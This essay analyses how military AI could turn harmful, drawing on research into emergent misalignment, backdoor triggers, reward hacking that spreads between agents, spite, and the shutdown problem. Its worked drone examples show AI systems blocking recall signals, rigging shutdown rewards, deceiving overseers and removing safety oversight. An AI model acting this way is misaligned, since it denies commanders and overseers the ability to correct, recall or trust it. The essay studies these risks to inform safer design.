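Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation spoil the task in which they arise. In 2025 researchers found that narrow training could also spoil a model's behaviour far beyond the task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no comment or warning. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

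When researchers asked the model about other subjects, it suggested that a bored user try expired medicines and that a user who had had enough of her husband consider a hitman. It also said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate rose to about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1, but weaker models showed almost no effect.

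Betley and colleagues also trained three sets of models for comparison: one on secure code, one to comply with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None of the three showed similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than their content. The model seems to learn which character it is playing, and someone who secretly plants security holes in a stranger's program is a villain, unlike a teacher who writes them for a class.

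In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found traces of such a character inside GPT-4o. They produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and also by reinforcement learning. They then identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they called a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced the bad behaviour. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

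Later work has confirmed the effect but made the rates look less reliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where the largest rise was 23 percentage points, on a test of deception. It also cites earlier work that found no effect from insecure code in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced misalignment too, but found it much more brittle than earlier papers implied. A few good examples seemed to cure it almost at once, though this result depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measured rates vary with the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Some tests also fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. The 20 percent figure therefore describes one model on one set of questions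 and cannot predict how often a military model would misbehave.

*Conditional misalignment (2026)* found that common remedies for misalignment can leave a model that behaves well in ordinary conversation but badly when a prompt resembles its original training. In its experiments on GPT-4o, placing questions inside computer code brought the misalignment back. A military model could similarly pass a test in plain English but fail when the same question appeared in a targeting form.

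An enemy could exploit this by slipping suitable examples into a weapon's training data. Betley and colleagues made models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. An enemy might choose a trigger that no tester would think of and later broadcast it over the battlefield.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Armies are unlikely to train a model on sabotage deliberately, but they could easily reward cheating by accident. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat in training, known as reward hacking, could become broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They trained it on programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the way to pass was to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in simulated situations, including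 one where it could use blackmail against a planned monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague to gain influence. They saw no such change in training runs where the model never learned to cheat.

OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, one of which was cheating about 80 percent of the time by the end of its training. Both scored zero on the main misalignment test, which detects talk of hitmen and world domination. But they were more deceptive than comparable models that did not cheat, and more likely to remove safety oversight when it got in the way of the task.

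That last finding is more worrying for weapons than the villainous conversation. It resembles the imaginary drone swarm that bombs its own command post because it loses points when recalled, but only partly. *Countdown-Code (2026)*, another experimental study of cheating models, distinguishes reward hacking from scheming, which requires deception in pursuit of a goal. It leaves open whether training that produces cheating also produces scheming, and whether reward hacking spreads beyond code.

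### Would learning to kill have the same effect?

The comparisons by Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to plan lethal attacks may not cause emergent misalignment, even though it is narrow training in harm. A model that learns from lawful strikes, openly ordered by officers, is doing what its users ask, like the model that wrote insecure code for a class. If apparent intent is what matters, it should learn to plan attacks as a soldier would without becoming hostile in other settings.

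Real military data could be more dangerous to train on. The records of any long war probably include reports that justify strikes on the wrong people. A model that learned to write such reports would be learning to conceal harm from the people relying on it, which is much closer to slipping security holes into code. Subtle faults may be worse than obvious ones, since Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after training on subtly wrong advice than on plainly absurd advice.

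An army would also want a model that doesn't refuse lethal requests. Wang and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's models without the usual safety training. Their GPT-4o version gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time before they trained it on anything bad, though only in a few narrow areas, such as replying to vulnerable users. When they used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, an o3-mini version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. When they instead trained models on written examples of bad advice, safety training made little difference.

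One possible remedy is to teach the model that killing enemy soldiers in war is legitimate. Jose and Stastny tested this kind of remedy on cheating in two ways. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, the model cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. When they instead trained the model beforehand on tens of thousands of artificial documents that presented cheating as acceptable, it said cheating was acceptable and defended that view in debate, but still became misaligned, more so than models that had never seen the documents. Jose and Stastny think that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

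Killing and bad character are also closely linked in much of what people write. If the result carries over, a model that can recite the law of war perfectly might still pick up a bad character from its combat training. This is an analogy, because Betley, Wang and their colleagues worked mainly with code, numbers and advice. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same set of strikes, giving some copies truthful reports and others false ones, and then compare how they behave on unrelated tasks.

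### Cheating that spreads between agents

Bad behaviour can also spread between AI systems after training. Yampolskiy warned in 2015 that a group of AIs might be dangerous even if each member was safe. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested a version of this idea in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

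Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, in which an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

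Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents limited the final share of cheaters to 12 percent.

The models' weights never changed during these experiments, so a test of one agent would have greatly underestimated how badly the team behaved. A drone swarm could have the same weakness if its members ran language models and shared a log. One drone might report a burnt-out lorry as a destroyed tank, and the automatic damage assessment might accept the claim. Other drones could then read the entry and start attacking wrecks, or lorries with people in them, even though the software on each drone had passed its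 trials.

The effect has clear limits. Every task was a programming problem, and faking a test result is dishonest but not hostile. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The effect also shrank when a fresh agent took over. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent had only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

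Agents can also police one another to some extent. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to fool the automatic proof checker, and others learned the trick from the shared library of accepted proofs. The trick spread in 27 minutes, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, but about a quarter reported the cheating. Those that reported it had no power to stop it, as Vaid notes, so a swarm would need some way to act on such reports.

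### Spite

Spite is the route most likely to produce actual malice. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define a spiteful agent as one that wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. They worry that competitive training could produce such agents. Military AI often trains competitively, for example in simulated dogfights, which are zero-sum games because one side's gain is the other's loss.

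In a zero-sum game, a spiteful AI pilot behaves just like one that only wants to win. Call the pilot's own result *u* and its opponent's result *v*. An ordinary pilot tries to maximise *u*. A spiteful one also values the opponent's loss, so it tries to maximise *u* − *sv*, where *s* measures the strength of its spite. In a zero-sum game *v* always equals −*u*, so *u* − *sv* becomes (1 + *s*)*u*, which is largest when *u* is largest. The two pilots therefore choose the same manoeuvres and earn the same rewards, and even a million fights would not show which one is spiteful.

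The ordinary pilot and the spiteful pilot can behave differently when both sides could gain. Suppose that withdrawing from a fight is worth 1 to each side, while attacking is worth 0 to the pilot and −10 to the enemy. The ordinary pilot withdraws. The spiteful pilot subtracts *s* times the enemy's payoff from its own, so it values withdrawal at 1 − *s* and attack at 10*s*, and it attacks if *s* is greater than 1/11. Even slight spite can therefore make it break a truce that would have benefited its own side.

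Tournaments can reward spite even when the game itself is not zero-sum. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes a player who occasionally gets the chance to make an opponent lose 100 points, secretly and without losing any itself. A player who cares only about its own total has no reason to do this, but one who cares about its rank always does, because the opponent may drop below it in the table. It would even give up a few of its own points for the chance. The foundation's remedy starts by randomly dividing the players into two groups. If players then face only the other group and are ranked only within their own, hurting an opponent no longer improves their rank.

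Macé and colleagues describe other ways spite could arise. A reputation for fighting regardless of losses can make opponents give way, so training might favour agents that really would fight that way. An AI that imitates people might also pick up their desire for revenge. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also suggest that competition could select for vengefulness and aggression in machines, as it may have done in human evolution. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* agreed that the human example makes spite in AI a real concern, but added that the comparison holds only if AI training includes competition between agents. Training military AI by self-play does include such competition.

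The argument shows only that zero-sum training would fail to remove spite, not that it would create it. Rewards that treat the two pilots equally don't favour the spiteful one. Spite also requires software that represents what its opponent wants, which a small flight-control network like the Delft drone's probably doesn't do. Macé and colleagues are unsure how training shapes an AI's final goals, and say they would lose interest in the problem if networks turned out not to learn goals about other agents' preferences. If spite did arise this way, its most likely victims would be enemy soldiers trying to surrender, because the training would have directed it at the enemy.

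### Laboratory models, weapons and indifference

Laboratory models differ from weapons in ways that weaken the evidence that a weapon would turn hostile. Emergent misalignment was found in large language models, and weaker models barely show it. The small networks that steer drones have no character for training to corrupt, so the finding applies mainly to general-purpose models used at a headquarters. The researchers also chose bad training data on purpose, and a careful arms developer would try to avoid such data. Reward hacking, however, can happen without anyone intending it.

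To wage a campaign against its own side, a command model would also have to hold the same hostile goal for weeks and hide it. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that recommended murder in one conversation out of five would alarm its users within a day. Such scattered bad answers are poor evidence that a model could sustain and conceal a goal. The results on deception and oversight are better evidence, but they come from short tests.

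The other main objection is that most misaligned goals involve indifference, which does less harm than hatred. The boat agent, for example, was indifferent to the race. A weapon with a badly chosen score would ignore people who did not affect that score, whereas a spiteful weapon would seek out people to harm. Deliberate extermination is therefore an unlikely result of a training mistake.

But indifference is more dangerous in a weapon than in a boat-racing game, because a weapon is already armed, works near people, and has been trained to remove obstacles by force. Its commanders are also unusually likely to become obstacles, because they decide which targets are off limits, control the ammunition and can order it to stop.

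## Why a weapon might not obey recall or shutdown

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that had killed its operator in a simulation. The drone's task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a person could approve or refuse each attack. The software earned points for destroying sites, so it lost a chance to score whenever the person refused. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. He said the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

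The host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, published his remarks, and they spread quickly on social media. Some newspapers presented the story as a real exercise. The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023), for example, cited an official as saying that it had happened in a virtual test staged by the US military. On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, even in simulation. He still called the result "a plausible outcome". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the events had occurred and could not trace the thought experiment's origin.

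Experts interviewed by the defence news site DefenseScoop doubted Hamilton's account from the start. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the incident could not have happened as Hamilton described. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, said learning agents often do surprising things, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controllers. He said they more often take instructions literally or find a hack, and gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before it lost.

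Killing the operator would be a hack of the same kind, but software that learns by trial and error would find it only after hitting the simulated operator by chance and scoring higher as a result. The simulation would need to contain an operator whom the drone could hit, and to let the drone fire without approval. The War Zone asked why designers would allow either, and why they would deduct points for attacks on their own side instead of blocking them. A general-purpose model could skip the trial and error because it already has information about what operators and radio masts do. The story is therefore far-fetched for a small drone of 2023, but less so for a capable model at a headquarters.

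### The incentive to block a recall

Suppose a drone's software chooses whichever action has the higher expected score. It scores 50 points if it continues its mission and 0 if its operators recall it, and it estimates a 30 percent chance of recall. If it leaves the radio alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 50 = 35. Blocking the recall signal subtracts 1 point but ensures that the mission continues, for a score of 50 − 1 = 49, so the software blocks the signal.

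A weapon might disobey a recall or shutdown order even if nobody programmed it with an instinct for survival. Staying in operation is an instrumental goal, one that helps with many other goals. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Colijn and Podar note that a unit ordered to defend a position "at all costs" might disregard a recall for the same reason.

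Blocking a recall raises the drone's expected score whenever it loses fewer points by blocking than the chance of a recall times the points at stake, here 0.3 × 50 = 15. If the chance of a recall were 1 percent, blocking would save the drone half a point on average, less than the one point it would lose by blocking. A drone could therefore leave its radio alone through years of routine missions and start to interfere with it in a crisis, when its operators were most likely to recall it.

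A penalty of more than 15 points for blocking the signal would remove the incentive to use the methods it covered, but not others. In Hamilton's story, the trainers penalised killing the operator but not destroying the communication tower. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that a penalty leaves the original incentive in place, so a capable system has reason to search for methods that its designers didn't list. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

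Soares and colleagues wanted a system with no such incentive in the first place, and introduced the term "corrigible" for it. A corrigible system meets at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, including in any new systems that it builds.

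They noted that simple programs are easy to shut down. Shutdown becomes a problem only when a system is generally intelligent enough to consider, for example, disabling the shutdown code or talking its programmers out of pressing the button. The network that steered the Delft racing drone could not do either of these things.

### Paying the weapon to accept a recall

If the software loses points when it is recalled, designers could give it the same number of points for accepting the recall. Soares and colleagues showed that this creates new problems, starting with how many points to give.

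Suppose the drone in the example receives *r* points when it is recalled. Leaving the radio alone is then worth 35 + 0.3*r* points, which beats the 49 points from blocking the signal only if *r* is more than about 46.7. But if *r* is too high, the drone does better by threatening its own side to provoke a recall. Suppose flying at a friendly village loses it 1 point and makes its operators recall it for certain. That is worth *r* − 1 points, which exceeds 35 + 0.3*r* once *r* passes about 51.4.

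A reward of 50 points for shutting down lies between these limits, but the limits move closer together as the drone loses fewer points by interfering. If it loses none, only a reward of exactly 50 works. Even that reward is correct only while the drone expects 50 points from its mission. If the drone finds a second missile site worth another 50, continuing is worth 100, and the drone again gains by blocking the signal.

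The reward for shutting down would therefore have to change with the drone's expected score. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had devised a method called utility indifference, which gives the software, when it is shut down, the score it could have expected without a shutdown. Soares and colleagues analysed a version in which the agent will not give up any points from its ordinary task to make a shutdown more or less likely, but they found two serious flaws in it.

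One flaw is that the agent can raise its score by rigging the shutdown. In their example, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points if it only watches. Suppose it builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button now stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score without a shutdown becomes 10. The compensation for a shutdown matches that score, so it rises to 10 as well. The agent now expects 10 points whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm. A drone with this scheme could arrange a recall whenever a mission went badly, and score as if it had gone well. If it couldn't trigger the recall directly, it might do something destructive to make its operators recall it.

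The other flaw is that the agent won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines it builds or programs obey the shutdown button too. The compensation makes up for whatever the agent would lose in a shutdown, so it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If a command system with this scheme were writing software for a thousand drones, it would leave out the recall code to save a second.

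Shutdown is also hard to define. Soares and colleagues asked whether a system running heavy machinery on a building site should stop at once, even though that might endanger people nearby. An aircraft has the same problem, since cutting its engines over a city could endanger people below.

### A machine that is unsure what its commander wants

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot treats the person's choice as evidence about what she wants.

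Suppose a drone can strike a target or stop. The target has a 0.6 probability of being a missile launcher, and destroying it would be worth +10 to the commander. It has a 0.4 probability of being a bus, and striking it would be worth −20. Striking without consulting the commander has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and stopping is worth 0. If the drone defers to a commander who knows exactly what the target is, she allows the good strike and prevents the bad one, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The drone keeps its off switch because the switch helps it do what the commander wants.

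Real commanders make mistakes. If the commander errs with probability *e*, whatever the target is, she allows the good strike with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*. Deferring to her is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. If she makes one error in ten decisions, deferring is still worth 4.6. If she errs more than about 43 percent of the time, the drone does better to stop without asking.

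An overconfident drone is more dangerous. Suppose its software puts the chance that the target is a launcher at 95 percent, when the true figure is still 60 percent. The drone calculates that acting alone is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, where *e* is the commander's error rate. If the commander errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 8.45, so the drone attacks without asking. Attacking is actually worth −2, compared with 4.6 for deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a machine will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and of little use if it is too uncertain.

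The machine may also have other ways to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that it might then disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that whether a machine defers to a person therefore depends on where it can get its information as well as on how accurate its confidence is.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out a more basic limitation of the off-switch game, which assumes that the machine is already trying to serve the person. A drone that has learned to maximise destroyed missile sites may infer from the commander's refusal that she dislikes the strike, but her dislikes don't affect its score. The game therefore offers little protection against reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation, the failures most likely to give a weapon a bad goal. The paper proposes a way to modify any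 goal so that the system accepts shutdown and neither prevents nor causes it, with an extension to cover new systems that it builds.

### Reasons to expect obedience

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that any of these arguments shows that a dangerous AI would be hard to stop. He accepts that survival may help with one of a system's goals, but argues that it may conflict with others, such as respecting people's wishes. A request to stop, he adds, is evidence that carrying on would do harm. He compares the machine to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A machine would have to be badly confused or care very little about people to continue towards a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and Thorstad thinks those who fear this outcome still need to defend the assumption that a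 machine would be like this.

Thorstad's argument is weaker for weapons than for other machines. A commander may recall a drone to save ammunition or because of peace talks, so a recall is often poor evidence that the attack would do harm. The enemy also has reason to send false recalls, so designers have to build a weapon that rejects some orders to stop. And some of the ways a weapon could acquire a hostile goal would leave it indifferent to people, which is the assumption Thorstad thinks needs defending.

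Thorstad also argues that some proposed solutions reduce performance too much. In one of them, another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, suggests training agents to have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that such agents give up whatever they could have achieved by running longer. This loss could be especially serious in a weapon, because a drone that didn't care how long it lasted might have no reason to block a recall but also no reason to dodge a missile.

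Training might also make obedience stable without any special scheme. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that if training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, a roughly obedient system may tend to correct its own remaining faults. According to *The Veto Variable*, no result yet settles whether he is right. Current AI models usually stop when told to, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found none that complied in every scenario.

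### When the radio link is poor or gone

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, an AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which one the code suits. The pair can expect 1 point if the assistant always asks before running the code, but 1.75 if it runs one type without asking and asks only about the other. Even a loyal assistant with a perfectly rational user therefore does best by sometimes acting without asking.

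A drone and its commander may each know something the other doesn't. The drone's camera shows the target, while the commander may know that friendly troops are about to enter the area. If either could send the other everything it knew, the other could safely make the decision. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which adding limited communication made the machine defer less, so a narrow channel does not necessarily give the commander partial control.

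If the link fails completely, the drone can no longer defer and must either act or stop. In the earlier example it should stop, because acting alone is worth −2. But acting becomes better than stopping once the chance that the target is a launcher exceeds two-thirds.

| Chance that the target is a launcher | Acting alone | Stopping | Deferring to a perfectly informed commander | Best choice with a link | Best choice without one |
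|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | Defer | Stop |
| 80% | 4 | 0 | 8 | Defer | Act |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | Defer | Act |

A drone that is 80 percent sure of its target might ask its commander before attacking. If it loses contact, it attacks without asking and hits a bus one time in five. It is still pursuing the goal its commander gave it, but nobody can recall it. Better software does not solve this problem. For instance, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of scoring rules can guarantee corrigibility, meaning that a machine accepts correction and shutdown, in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. But in that game a person can respond only if the machine can reach her.

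A lost link also makes it harder to tell what has gone wrong. A drone that has destroyed its own communication tower may look just like one that the enemy is jamming, because headquarters hears nothing from either.

### Why armed forces give up control

Armed forces often accept weaker control for ordinary military reasons, such as the need to withstand jamming. Robinson and Bridgewater report in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* that the deputy commander of NATO's Air Command, at the conference where Hamilton spoke, included electronic warfare among the main lessons of the war in Ukraine. Once the enemy jams its radio, a drone that needs constant instructions is useless, but one that can finish the mission alone is still a threat. This helps to explain why some drones in Ukraine already attack without a link.

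A weapon might also not wait for a person because delay can do harm in combat, which the off-switch game leaves out. In the 80 percent case, deferring is worth 8 and acting at once is worth 4. If the launcher is about to fire and each second of delay subtracts 1 point, the advantage of asking disappears after four seconds. Waiting ten seconds for a commander is then worse than acting at once, even if she is always right. The War Zone expected the military to increasingly see operators in the loop as a hindrance, particularly in swarms, which become more effective with more autonomy.

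Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has described a conflict that arises when autonomous weapons fight each other. Commanders need to predict what their weapons will do, which favours simple, clear rules. But an enemy can exploit a weapon it can predict, so there is also a reason to make weapons flexible and able to improvise. That may make them harder for their own side to predict as well.

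Designers can partly avoid this conflict. A drone can choose its evasive turns at random and still fly home whenever it receives a genuine recall. The enemy gains little from knowing about the recall rule unless they can forge the signal. It is much harder to make the drone's response to losing contact both predictable and safe from exploitation, because anyone with a strong enough jammer can cut off contact. If the enemy knows that a drone gives up when it loses contact, they can defeat it by jamming its signal.

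### Stopping or continuing after losing contact

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when it loses contact. It can stop attacking and return home, complete only an attack that a person has already approved, or go on choosing targets.

| Response to lost contact | If the enemy is jamming | If the software has a hostile goal |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and return | The mission fails | The attack ends, if the software cannot override the stop |
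| Complete the approved attack | That attack can continue, but no new ones can start | The harm stays limited to the approved target, if the software cannot override the limit |
| Go on choosing targets | The mission can continue | Operators have no control until contact returns |

Making the drone stop whenever it loses contact also reverses the incentive in Hamilton's story, so that the software scores better by protecting the communication tower. In the recall example, blocking the signal was worth 49 points because the drone could continue without it. Under the stopping rule, blocking is worth −1, because the drone scores nothing and still loses 1 point for blocking, while leaving the radio alone is still worth 35.

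This works only if the software cannot fake contact or disable the mechanism that stops it. Designers could put that mechanism in separate hardware, which would cut power to the weapons unless it kept receiving a coded signal that the main software could not produce. The War Zone, discussing Hamilton's story, suggested a similar remote kill switch isolated from the drone's other systems, or a way to shut off its weapons or engine directly.

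An enemy can also stop a drone that is designed to stop when it loses contact, by jamming its signal. When an army flies 100 missions and the enemy jams 40, drones that stop lose all 40. Drones that continue may complete them, but commanders can't recall any. If commanders would normally have recalled one mission in twenty, continuing means 38 attacks that they wanted and two that they did not. An army at war might well accept the two unwanted attacks to keep the other 38.

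But the average is misleading, because many missions may need to be recalled at once. After a ceasefire, commanders would want all 40 drones back, and a fault in shared software could make all 40 dangerous on the same day. One compromise is to let a weapon continue without contact only for a limited time or within a limited area. A drone with a 20-minute limit could still do great harm in that time, but it would then have to stop, even if the jamming continued.

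## How many machines a catastrophe would take, and what limits them

A single rogue drone could not kill anywhere near a million people, the threshold Maas and colleagues set for a global catastrophe, unless it carried a far more destructive weapon. Without such a weapon, reaching that threshold would take a vast number of machines, which someone would have to pay for, build and maintain.

### The price of killing everyone

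In his 2018 paper *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, the risk researcher Alexey Turchin calculated the cost of killing everyone on Earth with small drones. He began with a deliberately oversimplified model in which every drone works, each kills one person and destroys itself, and nobody has any defence. He rounded the world's population up to ten billion and priced each drone at $30, the price of a cheap camera drone. The drones would cost $300 billion, excluding delivery. Turchin thought this was too much even for a superpower, which he expected to spend at most about $100 billion on such a weapon.

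For $100 billion to buy ten billion drones, each would have to cost $10. Turchin thought mass production could bring the price lower. He used a common rule that the unit cost of industrial goods falls by a fixed percentage whenever output doubles. By his estimate, making a thousand times as many drones would cut the unit cost sevenfold, or about 18 percent per doubling. If the cheapest drones cost a little under $10 in bulk, they would then cost about $1.30. But that starting price is for a toy, which lacks some of the parts an armed drone would need to find people by itself and attack them.

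Turchin listed four conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk:

1. General AI arrives late compared with narrow AI and advances in manufacturing.
2. Drones become extremely cheap, at less than $1 each.
3. Defences against drones lag behind the drones.
4. Armed forces around the world come to treat swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians.

The first condition answers an objection that superintelligent AI would appear before anyone could build such a swarm. It matters less to the long-term fear about weapons, because in that scenario the advanced AI could command the swarm. Turchin also pointed out that once a large robotic army exists, the software that turns it against humanity doesn't need to be clever. A hostile AI would therefore need less capability if a state kept more armed machines ready.

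He concluded that drone swarms could possibly wipe out humanity by themselves but were unlikely to, and put the chance at about 1 percent. He did not derive that number from the model, so it is best read as a judgement that the risk is small. He worried more that swarms would add to the destruction of a world war also fought with nuclear and biological weapons, and so help bring down civilisation.

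### The price of a million deaths

Killing a million people would take far fewer machines than causing extinction. In a post for the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre estimated that small anti-personnel drones could plausibly cost $100 each with near-future technology and mass production. He assumed that half would fail, which raises the cost per death to $200, and doubled that to cover delivery. This gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. At the same rate, a million deaths would take two million drones and cost $400 million.

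Aguirre considered this about as cost-effective as a nuclear strike on a large city, and far cheaper to develop. Maas and colleagues compared his $40 million with the prices of existing weapons. An American Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million, and estimates for a North Korean warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. They thought swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than most weapons of mass destruction. They also cited a 1969 UN study, which they warned was outdated, that put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at $2,000 with conventional weapons and $800 with nuclear ones. Adjusted for inflation, the nuclear figure would be roughly $7,000 today, far more than Aguirre's $400, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

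These comparisons matter to a government that is choosing a weapon for mass killing. A nuclear power already has one, so it has little reason to buy a swarm for that purpose. A hostile AI, however, would use whatever weapons its army had already bought for ordinary war. Turchin noted that arms races produce far larger arsenals than any single attack requires, and that these could later be used by accident against unintended targets.

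Maas and colleagues had stronger doubts about supply. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Jane's that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. About five million consumer drones were sold in 2020 alone, so they accepted that attacks on the scale of a global catastrophe might be possible if all commercial production switched to weapons, and that states facing a major war could expand production quickly. But they thought a swarm large enough for that was unrealistic in the near future, for industrial and political reasons, and that AI used around nuclear weapons was much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

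### Drone production since the forecast

The war in Ukraine has overtaken the forecast. Most of the growth has been in first-person-view (FPV) drones, small and cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. When the full-scale invasion began in February 2022, Ukraine was producing about 3,000 drones of all kinds, nearly all of them imported whole from China, according to an analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026). Its forces expected to receive three million FPV drones in 2025, nearly two and a half times the 2024 total, according to the defence minister's figures reported in *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (Zadorozhnyy, 2025).

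Estimates of how many drones Ukraine could make in 2026 vary widely. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council put the industry's capacity at more than eight million FPV drones a year, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). A serviceman and former member of parliament estimated eight to nine million in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Independent analysts expected only five or six million drones, including naval ones, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque*.

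Orders support a figure below the highest claims. By October 2026, the defence ministry's purchasing agency had contracted for 54 percent more FPV drones than in all of 2025, according to UA.News' *In 2026, DOT contracted for 300% more drones than last year* (2026). The agency supplied 2.4 million in 2025, so if it contracted for about as many that year as it delivered, the new contracts cover roughly 3.7 million. The year was not over and the agency is not the only buyer, but this is still far below nine million. Deliveries are rising fast, at almost 3.7 times the level of the same period in 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).

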